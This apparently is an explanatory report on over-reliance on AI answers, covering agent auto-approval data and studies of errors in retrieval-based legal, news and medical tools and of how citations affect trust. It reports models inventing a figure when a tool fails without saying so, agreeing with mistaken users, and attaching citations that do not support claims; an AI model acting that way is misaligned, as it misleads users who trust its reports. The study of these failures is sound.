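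Letting an agent do more at a time isn't necessarily careless. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate how well users knew the subject of their task in about 400,000 sessions. The agent took about five actions per message in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. Yet 28–33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% of novice sessions.

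The expertise ratings measure familiarity with the subject, not experience with Claude Code. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she specifies exactly which bookkeeping rules a program must follow. The ratings aren't fully independent of the results. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user, which may depend partly on how well the session was going. Anthropic also couldn't see whether the code worked, or whether anyone used it, after the session ended.

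### Experience, better models and people who leave

The rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions could occur even if no user changed their behavior. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them always approve its actions automatically while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but 50 of the 80 stop using it, the share who approve automatically rises to 40% (20 of 50) because cautious users left.

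When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who keep failing seem less likely to reach their 750th session, although abandoning a session isn't the same as abandoning the product. Those who get there are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic's chart includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study was published on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions in those five months would take about five a day.

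Models can improve during the same months. A person may do her 700th session with a better model than she used in her first, so she could have good reason to approve more even if she has learned nothing about the agent. In the expertise study, success rates rose between October 2025 and April 2026, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Better models could explain both changes, but so could a shift in who used the product and what they used it for.

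Each explanation predicts something different.

| Why automatic approval rises | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The same people over time, using one model | They approve more automatically as they gain sessions |
| Better models | People with equally many sessions, before and after a new model | Those using the new model approve more automatically |
| Departures | The first sessions of people who later left and people who stayed | Those who stayed approved more automatically from the beginning |

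Anthropic offers one piece of evidence that better models aren't the whole explanation. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. People may have gradually let the agent do more, but they may also have given it larger tasks, and Anthropic was improving the rest of the product at the same time. The chart of approval by number of sessions doesn't separate these causes.

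The number of sessions is also a crude measure of what someone has learned. De Jong describes a study in which Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players' use of AI feedback. The players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to engage with it. Developers with the same number of sessions may differ in the same way.

An extended version of the dangerous-command test could directly measure how experience affects over-reliance. Researchers could recruit new users who agree to occasional tests, keep them on one model, and show each a harmless imitation of a dangerous command at random times over several months. They would also need to keep testing people who lose interest, perhaps by paying them to return, so that the final results don't come only from satisfied users.

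## Tests of why errors remain when models use retrieval and tools

How many wrong answers people accept depends partly on how many a model gives them. Researchers can count a product's wrong answers by asking it questions with known answers and grading its responses, and sometimes they can work out where an error came from. These tests don't involve users, so they can't show whether anyone would have believed a wrong answer. They also go out of date quickly because companies keep replacing the models behind their products.

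### One question, step by step

Suppose Erik asks a chatbot with web search how much notice his landlord must give before raising the rent. In this invented example, his city raised the legal minimum from 30 days to 60 in January. The answer can go wrong at any of eight steps.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The model answers "30 days" from training, without searching |
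| Writing the query | The query leaves out the name of the city |
| Finding pages | The search returns pages about eviction notices |
| Choosing among pages | The model uses a blog post from before the new law |
| Reading | The page gives 60 days for rent increases and 30 for repairs, and the model takes the 30 |
| Resolving a conflict with training | The page gives 60 days, but the model sticks to the 30 that was common in its training text |
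| Composing the answer | The model adds that Erik can withhold rent if the notice is late, which no page mentions |
| Attaching a source | The answer is right, but the link leads to a page about deposits |

A system with eight steps can fail often even if each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, all eight succeed only 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. The share of correct answers could be higher, because a poor query may still turn up the right page, and a model that finds nothing useful may know the answer from training.

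Real products have failed at several of these steps. Many of the known cases come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal research tools first posted as a preprint in 2024.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model used retrieval. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, put the same medical questions to ChatGPT twice, 20 months apart, without switching on search. They couldn't verify whether it had retrieved anything on its own.

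Writing a good query can require knowing what the question is about. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI, a tool from the publisher Thomson Reuters, by asking whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was about negligence. It probably searched before identifying the legal issue.

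Software that searches by similarity finds text that resembles the question but may not answer it. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a tool from the publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it described a real case called *Luther v. Locke*. They think the software matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge", which occurs nine times in the short court order.

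A relevant page can still be out of date or unsuitable. Lexis+ AI gave a standard for abortion cases that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked to a later case that was still valid but described the old standard. In EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by an association of public broadcasters, Google's assistant Gemini answered a question about a gesture by Elon Musk by presenting jokes from a satirical French radio programme as fact.

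Models also misread relevant pages. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, reported that a court had recognised players' rights to content they created in the game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the company being sued. In four of the ten Westlaw errors that Magesh and colleagues list, the tool stated the opposite of the court's decision.

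Some apparent misreadings may occur because the model never received the relevant text. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains that retrieval systems usually divide documents into chunks and pass only some of them to the model. If a rule is in one chunk and its exception is in the next, the model may get only the rule. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had missed a key detail or never received it.

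Conflicts between retrieved text and a model's training are even harder to detect from outside. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may have been trained on far more text supporting a general rule than a special exception, and may follow the general rule even when the retrieved page contains the exception. They present this as a risk rather than an observation.

Sometimes the answer includes claims that aren't in the retrieved documents. For example, Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, seemingly by extrapolating from a 1996 court case it had retrieved.

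Tools can also cite the wrong source or none at all. Gemini's citation for the French radio programme led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases flagged as no longer valid. If so, the claims most likely to be false have no source for readers to check.

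### When the model calls a tool

Models can make similar errors with other tools. Suppose someone asks for the monthly payment on a loan of $200,000 over 25 years at 6% interest. A loan calculator gives $1,289. The model might use the wrong tool, for example by searching the web and reporting the average payment in an article. It might use the right tool with the wrong input, entering 20 years instead of 25, which gives $1,433. Or it might misread the result and present the total interest as the total repayment.

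The calculator might also fail to respond, and the model may then write a plausible figure of its own without mentioning the failure. The user then has no reason to treat that figure differently from a calculated one.

Developers can test for such failures separately from errors about the world. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company scored factual and input hallucinations separately, and the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

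A calculator doesn't make the arithmetic mistakes a model might, so the remaining errors are mostly in what the model enters and how it reports the result. A user who has learned to check a model's sums would have to check these instead. If the model entered the wrong loan term, 20 years, and reported a payment of $1,433, redoing the calculation for a 20-year loan would confirm that figure. She would find the mistake only by comparing the 20 years with her own question.

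### False answers, missing support and false sources

Graders can mean several things when they say that an answer with a source is wrong. Erik's question shows the differences.

| | Answer | Linked page | What Erik finds if he opens the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 30 days | 60 days | The error |
| True but unsupported | 60 days | Nothing about notice | No support for a correct answer |
| Faithful to a false source | 30 days | 30 days, from before the new law | Apparent confirmation of the error |

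If the source is wrong, opening the link could make Erik more confident in a false answer. To catch the error, he would need to notice the page's date or compare the page with another source.

Researchers and companies define hallucination differently. Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it contains anything false or cites a source that doesn't support it, which covers all three of Erik's cases. They call a correct answer with no source incomplete. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the retrieved text, even when that text is wrong, so they would call the third case grounded. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

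*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A product can do very well on the first test without settling the other two. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a medical tool that uses retrieval, and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They didn't test whether the references supported the tool's medical claims. The result is good evidence against invented references in this product, but it doesn't rule out any of Erik's three cases.

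### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two rates to measure how well sources support an answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's claims that its sources support, and citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claim they accompany. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) describe recall as coverage and precision as sufficiency.

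Suppose the chatbot gives Erik an answer with five claims and five citations.

| Claim | Citations | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The notice period is 60 days | City website (supports it) | yes |
| 2. The notice must be in writing | City website (supports it) | yes |
| 3. Email doesn't count as writing | Law firm's page (doesn't mention email) | no |
| 4. Late notice makes the increase void | None | no |
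| 5. Tenants can appeal within 14 days | Tenants' union and newspaper (both support it) | yes |

The sources support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 80%. A developer who looked only at precision could raise it to 100% by removing every citation except the first, but recall would then drop to 20%.

Neither rate measures whether the claims are true. Claim 4 might be correct, and claim 5 might be false if the appeal period has changed since the newspaper and the tenants' union wrote about it. The rates also depend on how the grader divides the answer into claims and how she treats a source that supports only part of a claim. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also mention that a model can wrongly combine several sources into one statement. Each source may then support part of the statement while none supports its conclusion.

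A model can also have high recall and still give many imperfect answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported by sources, an answer with ten claims has only a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of being fully supported. SourceCheckup, an audit of medical answers, tested whether models' statements had support in the sources they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models used retrieval.

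The medical comparison by Ekenci and Altan has more recent figures, from August 2026. Of the sources that ChatGPT gave, 86.4% fully supported the claims attributed to them, about 11% partly supported them, and 2.6% didn't support them at all. The share of sources that support their claims is a form of precision, and here it is 86%, or 97% if partial support counts.

Ekenci and Altan asked for these references after each answer, so the model may have looked for sources that fitted what it had already written rather than basing the answer on sources. Citations that a model includes without being asked could have higher or lower precision.

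### Errors in legal research tools

In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues tested such claims by legal publishers with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't choose questions according to the results. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

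| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave so few complete answers. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, whereas the other two tools tested could search court decisions and statutes. When Ask Practical Law AI did give an answer with a source, it was wrong nearly half the time.

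The study also comes close to comparing a model with and without retrieval. GPT-4 on its own hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, while Westlaw's tool, which also appeared to run on GPT-4, hallucinated on 33%. But the researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, and Westlaw's tool gave no complete answer to a quarter of the questions. On the questions each system did answer, Westlaw's tool wasn't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Some of the ten-point improvement may therefore have come from answering less often.

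Answer length also contributed to errors, because a longer answer contains more claims that could be false. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten claims has a 26% chance.

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and judge what had contributed to each hallucination.

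| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply (wrong court, overruled, etc.) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Some hallucinations had more than one cause, so the columns add up to over 100%. Better search would have prevented many of Lexis+ AI's errors but fewer of Westlaw's, because Westlaw often found useful documents and drew the wrong conclusion from them. The percentages are based on small numbers of answers. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 34 questions, so its 47% is about 16 answers. The researchers saw which documents the software had found, but not which passages it gave the model.

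The hallucination rates don't represent ordinary legal work, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, including some about recent changes in the law and disagreements between courts. Hallucinations were also common on general legal questions, such as those in the bar exam. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, where a model that simply agrees with its user would do badly.

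### Errors in answers about the news

EBU tested AI assistants on news, where the facts change every day. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from these broadcasters rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

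| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The 45% counts answers with any significant issue, including poor sourcing, so it isn't an error rate in the usual sense. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and significant sourcing problems affected 31%. The sourcing category includes claims that the linked page didn't support, answers with no sources and unverifiable claims about sources, so it combines low precision with low recall. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue would fall from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing issue would fall from 31% to 18%.

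Answers about fast-moving and detailed stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Old pages about an earthquake stay online with figures that were right when written, so a model can repeat a figure accurately and still give an outdated answer.

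The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier round by the BBC. Ask Practical Law AI often declined, so comparing error rates alone would make it look better than it was for someone who needed an answer.

The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which most people wouldn't do. This may have caused sourcing problems that are otherwise rare, such as an assistant attributing a claim to the requested broadcaster because it couldn't find a suitable article. The journalists were also grading how competitors for their audience used their work, and the EBU wants publishers to have more control over how AI companies use it. This is a reason for some caution about borderline ratings, though anyone can easily confirm that a link leads to the wrong video.

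### How far error rates have fallen

The legal figures are more than two years old, and LexisNexis had already released a second version of its tool when the preprint came out. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal research journal LLRX, advises reading the study with caution because it seems to have tested older versions. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) finds that errors have fallen fairly consistently with each generation of models. The figures of 17% and 33% therefore show that retrieval didn't eliminate errors in 2024, but they aren't estimates for the products lawyers use today.

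The news answers improved within months. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. This is the project's fairest comparison because the other broadcasters joined only for the second study.

The medical comparison extends to August 2026. Ekenci and Altan put 61 questions about testicular cancer to GPT-4o in December 2024 and later repeated them word for word with GPT-5.6 Luna. Two urologists graded the answers against the European guidelines in force at the time.

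| | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 53 of 61 (87%) | 57 of 61 (93%) |
| High-quality sources | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Sources that fully supported the claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Average quality rating (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 4.82 |

The number of inaccurate answers fell from eight to four. No accurate answer got worse, but with only four changes the result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). Two of the four remaining inaccurate answers were about cancer stages, and another made radiotherapy seem useful for more patients than the guidelines recommend.

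Ratings of how well an answer flowed and how useful it would be to a patient rose much more clearly than accuracy, and nearly every 2026 answer scored close to the maximum. The sources also came much more often from journals, government agencies and medical organisations, but their support for the claims improved less. The urologists knew which year each answer came from, which could have influenced their ratings. Still, a patient reading the 2026 answers would have had fewer outward signs of which four were misleading.

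Developers report lower rates, though they usually count something else. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 says that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The two figures are compatible, because if 0.8% of claims are wrong independently of one another, an answer with about seven claims has a 5.8% chance of containing a wrong one. A company advertising its model would prefer the first figure, but the second is closer to what a user encounters. OpenAI used another AI model with web access to grade the answers, so both figures also depend on how well that model noticed errors.

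Newer models don't always make fewer errors. The share of answers with a major error was 7.3% for GPT-5, then rose to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 before falling to 5.8%. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI later claimed that in its own test, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. A relative reduction doesn't show the actual rate, since falls from 20% to 9.5% and from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%.

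Comparing results from different years can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the models, the search software, the interface and the pages on the web all changed. Neither the news study nor the medical comparison switched search on and off in the same model. A test that did so would need to report both the answers search corrected and the correct answers it made wrong. For example, if a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong without search, and search corrects 7 of these but introduces 2 new errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Two of the five remaining errors are then on questions the model would have answered correctly without search, and both answers may link to the page that misled it.

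### Why a lower error rate doesn't settle how many errors people accept

Tests measure how often a model is wrong, but not how many questions people ask it or what share of its errors they accept. Retrieval could change the share of errors people accept even if their habits stay the same, because it may remove some kinds of error more than others.

A lawyer can expose an invented court case fairly easily by trying to look it up, but it takes more work to spot a real case that doesn't support the claim. Magesh and colleagues point out that the user has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with what the tool wrote. They consider errors of this kind potentially more dangerous than fabrication.

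The next table gives invented numbers for 100 questions. In this example, users accept a quarter of the obvious errors and three-quarters of the subtle ones, with or without retrieval.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 12 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 8 | 6 |
| All errors | 20 | 8 |
| Errors accepted | 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 |
| Share of errors accepted | 45% | 63% |

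Retrieval removes 60% of the errors but only 44% of those that users accept. The over-reliance rate, which is the share of errors that users accept, therefore rises from 45% to 63%, even though users are just as careful as before. A researcher who compared users of the two systems might wrongly conclude that sources had made people complacent, because the errors that were easy to spot had disappeared. To avoid this mistake, an experiment needs to show the same wrong answers to people with and without sources.

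The users in this example are still better off, since they accept five errors instead of nine, unless the better system leads them to ask twice as many questions. In that case, they may be worse off if they used to take the extra questions to a doctor, but perhaps not if they used to guess.

Checking every source isn't a realistic way to catch errors in long answers. In the audit by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence returned about 33 citations per prompt. A doctor who spent a minute on each would need more than half an hour to check one answer, and a minute is hardly enough to judge whether a medical paper supports a claim. As errors become rarer, she has to open more sources to find one. If 2.6% of citations don't support their claims, as in Ekenci and Altan's 2026 answers, she would have to check about 38 on average to find one that doesn't. She should save her checks for the few claims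 that would do serious harm if they were wrong.

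## Experiments on whether sources reduce over-reliance

Erik's chatbot might wrongly give the notice period as 30 days but link to a city page that says 60. He can catch the error by opening the link. If he doesn't open it, the link may make him more likely to accept the error, because an answer that links to the city's website looks better researched than one without a link.

Researchers can measure the balance of these two effects by showing people the same wrong answers and randomly choosing who gets sources. But because the researchers choose the sources and participants know they are being studied, the results don't show how often people open links in ordinary use.

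### The same errors with and without sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, with answers from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Half of the answers had an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details) and half had three clickable links, arranged so that each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once. Participants could open the links but weren't supposed to search the web, and they never learned which answers were right.

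Each question had two possible answers. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). The researchers picked 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
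| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by about 6 points when there was one. They also made people somewhat more likely to accept right answers, so they didn't simply make people more suspicious overall. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

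The 6-point drop matters more in practice, because chatbots normally explain their answers, but it is also less certain. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 12 points to almost no change. The paper's own statistical model showed no sign that explanations altered the effect of sources, so the true drop may be about 8 points with or without them. But over-reliance was almost the same for an explanation with sources as for a bare answer (76.9% against 78.2%).

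When shown only Theta's answer, participants agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because the questions were misleading. Most people in the trial run had picked the wrong option without any help, so someone who ignored Theta would still have agreed with its errors more than half the time. Participants didn't give their own answer first, so the experiment can't show how often Theta made someone give up a correct one. The comparison between rows is still fair, because all four used the same questions.

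The best display also depends on how accurate the model is. If a model is right with probability a, and people behave as they did with Theta, they will answer correctly with probability

0.734a + 0.318(1 − a)

when they see sources alone, and

0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)

when they also see an explanation. The two are equal when a is about 57%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, sources alone give 69% right answers and sources with an explanation give 74%, even though the explanation leads people to accept more errors. Someone who accepted everything from that model would get 90%. People would probably trust such a model more than they trusted Theta, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that a display can reduce over-reliance and still leave users with fewer right answers.

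### What opening the links achieved

Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers with sources. Most (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them.

| | Right answers when Theta was right | Right answers when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
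| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 13 percentage points more often than people who didn't. But Kim and colleagues didn't randomise who opened links, so the people who did may have been more careful in general or may already have doubted the answer.

Even among participants who opened a link, 63% accepted the wrong answer. The researchers took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. But someone who opens one of three pages may pick one that doesn't settle the question, or miss the sentence that settles it.

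Sources also seem to have helped a little when people didn't open them (24.2% against 19.5%). If unopened links only made answers look more credible, people should have accepted more errors, not fewer. The difference could be chance, or seeing full web addresses in Theta's answers may have made people think again. The people who left links closed are also a different group from everyone who saw an answer without links. A better test would take the 189 people who never opened a link and compare how they responded to answers with and without sources.

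Other measures show the credibility effect more clearly. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. In written comments, 29 participants treated sources as a sign of credibility, saying they had disagreed with Theta when it gave none. Forty-five used sources as evidence, saying they had disagreed with Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources.

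A simple formula relates the two effects. Let c be the share of wrong answers whose sources people open, b the increase in acceptance when sources are present but closed, and d the decrease in acceptance when people open them. Sources then change the over-reliance rate by

(1 − c)b − cd.

If people open sources for a quarter of wrong answers, sources reduce over-reliance only if d is more than three times b. If they open them for a tenth, d has to be more than nine times b. In the experiment with Theta, b appears to have been zero or negative, so sources helped although few people opened them. The experiment didn't test sources that repeated Theta's errors. With such sources, d could be negative, and opening them would then make people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

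### Watching people check

In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT during a video call while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants accepted nine of those wrong answers. They accepted 33 of the 34 correct ones.

Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT for sources or telling it that it was wrong. They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

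Checking sources worked better. Over both rounds, participants looked at sources in 30 cases. In seven of these, they answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in four they accepted its error. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the mistake after reading the sources.

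Participants in this study checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Kim and colleagues note that thinking aloud can change what people do, and participants may feel they ought to check sources when a researcher is listening. The researchers deliberately recruited people with different amounts of experience with language models, but 16 people are too few to compare daily users with newcomers.

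### Do random citations increase trust?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were cut to three sentences if they were longer. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search on the answer, and for others, from earlier participants' questions, so were usually unrelated to the topic.

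Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and they gave lower ratings to the answers they checked.

The paper's most striking claim is that trust rose even when the citations were random. The evidence for it is indirect. In a regression that adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, having any citation adds 0.394 points to an answer's rating and having a random one takes off 0.268. An answer with a random citation should therefore get

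0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

points more than an answer with none. But the fact that 0.394 is clearly above zero doesn't mean that 0.126 is. A rough calculation from the standard errors and the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.3. The true interval is probably wider, because the regression treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people.

Ding and colleagues also compared random citations directly with no citations, but they included answers with random citations only if the participant had checked the citation. These answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference wasn't significant. People probably check answers they already doubt, so this comparison is weak evidence about the great majority of citations, which nobody checked.

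The experiment's layout gives a better argument for the claim. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it. People left more than nine in ten cited answers unchecked, so most of the trust they gained from valid citations must have come from seeing a number in brackets. A random citation's number should have had the same effect.

The same argument casts doubt on the finding that people trusted random citations less than valid ones. If the type of citation could affect ratings only in the tenth of answers that people checked, checking a random citation would have to lower the rating by about 2.7 points to produce the average gap of 0.27. Yet checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. The researchers also tested whether people trusted later answers less after finding an irrelevant citation,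 and found no such drop. Chance differences between the people in the two groups seem a more likely explanation for the gap.

These results don't measure over-reliance, because the researchers didn't record which answers were right, and many probably were. If a participant rated a correct answer 8 out of 10 because it had a number after it, she had a poor reason for trusting it, but she hadn't accepted an error.

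### Faulty links in AI search

A much larger experiment also separated valid links from faulty ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine search queries about topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI search, and the researchers randomly kept or removed the links, among other changes to the display. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

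Links raised this score by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. Both effects are small and less certain than they appear in the main analysis, which treats each person's nine ratings as independent. The researchers also repeatedly reshuffled who belonged to which group, to see how often chance alone would produce such a result. This gave the effect on trust a p-value of 0.03, rather than below 0.001.

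To test faulty links, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by 0.021 points, which wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that even invalid links increase trust.

The result is weaker than it sounds because only one link in an answer was faulty, and a participant who opened another would have found a proper source. The confidence interval also allows for a drop of almost 0.05 points, about half the increase that links produced. The experiment found little loss of trust from one bad link, but it didn't test answers whose links were all bad.

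Two of the nine answers contained real errors by Google's system. One was supposed to list government policies to fight inflation, but it included higher government spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", a title that was enough to reveal the mistake. Participants still trusted this answer significantly more when it came with links. This is the study's best evidence that sources can make an answer seem credible even when their content contradicts it. However, it concerns only one of the nine topics, and links had no significant effect on trust in the other flawed answer, which was about vaccines.

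On average, people who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people who saw the same answer without them. That is enough time for little more than a glance at a link, though some may have opened a page and read it. Seeing a faulty link in the first answer didn't predict lower trust in that answer or in later ones.

### Search results instead of an answer

Users of an ordinary search engine have to read the sources unless a page or its summary happens to contain a ready-made answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, compared this with asking a model. In the spring of 2023, 90 people each took the role of someone choosing delivery vehicles. From each of five pairs of cars, they picked the one they thought had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine that returned links, and the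 rest used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in text and showed no sources.

On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and people using the model took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. The fifth pair included the Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to report this car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task asked for the space with the seats down. On this pair, people using the search engine were right 93% of the time, compared with 47% for people using the model.

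Of the 51 people with the model, the 24 (47%) who received correct information chose the right car, and all 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong one. After getting the wrong answer, none of the 27 asked the model again about a particular car or measurement. They had little reason to suspect an error, since the model had been reliable until then and its answers included nothing to check them against. Afterwards, people with the model rated its results as highly for reliability as the other group rated the search engine's.

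The 11 people who asked four or more questions all got correct information. GPT-3.5 made errors mainly when people pasted in the whole comparison, and it was more accurate when they asked for one fact at a time. Those 11 people avoided the error by splitting up the question, so they didn't need to spot it.

The experiment shows that people can find the right answer by reading sources, but it can't show whether sources reduce over-reliance on the model, because the search engine group never saw the model's error. A direct test would have added a third group that got the model's wrong answer along with links to the carmakers' specifications.

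### Showing people what to check

In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to direct people's attention to the numbers most likely to be wrong. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, and the researchers coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less. Each of the 120 participants saw red and green highlighting, red alone or none.

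On the task where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 58% of those with red and green highlighting and 53% of those with red alone. The improvement came mostly from people asking again. The table covers participants who began by asking the model for the whole comparison.

| | Asked a useful follow-up when the model was reliable | Asked one when it tended to be wrong |
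|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Highlighting | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

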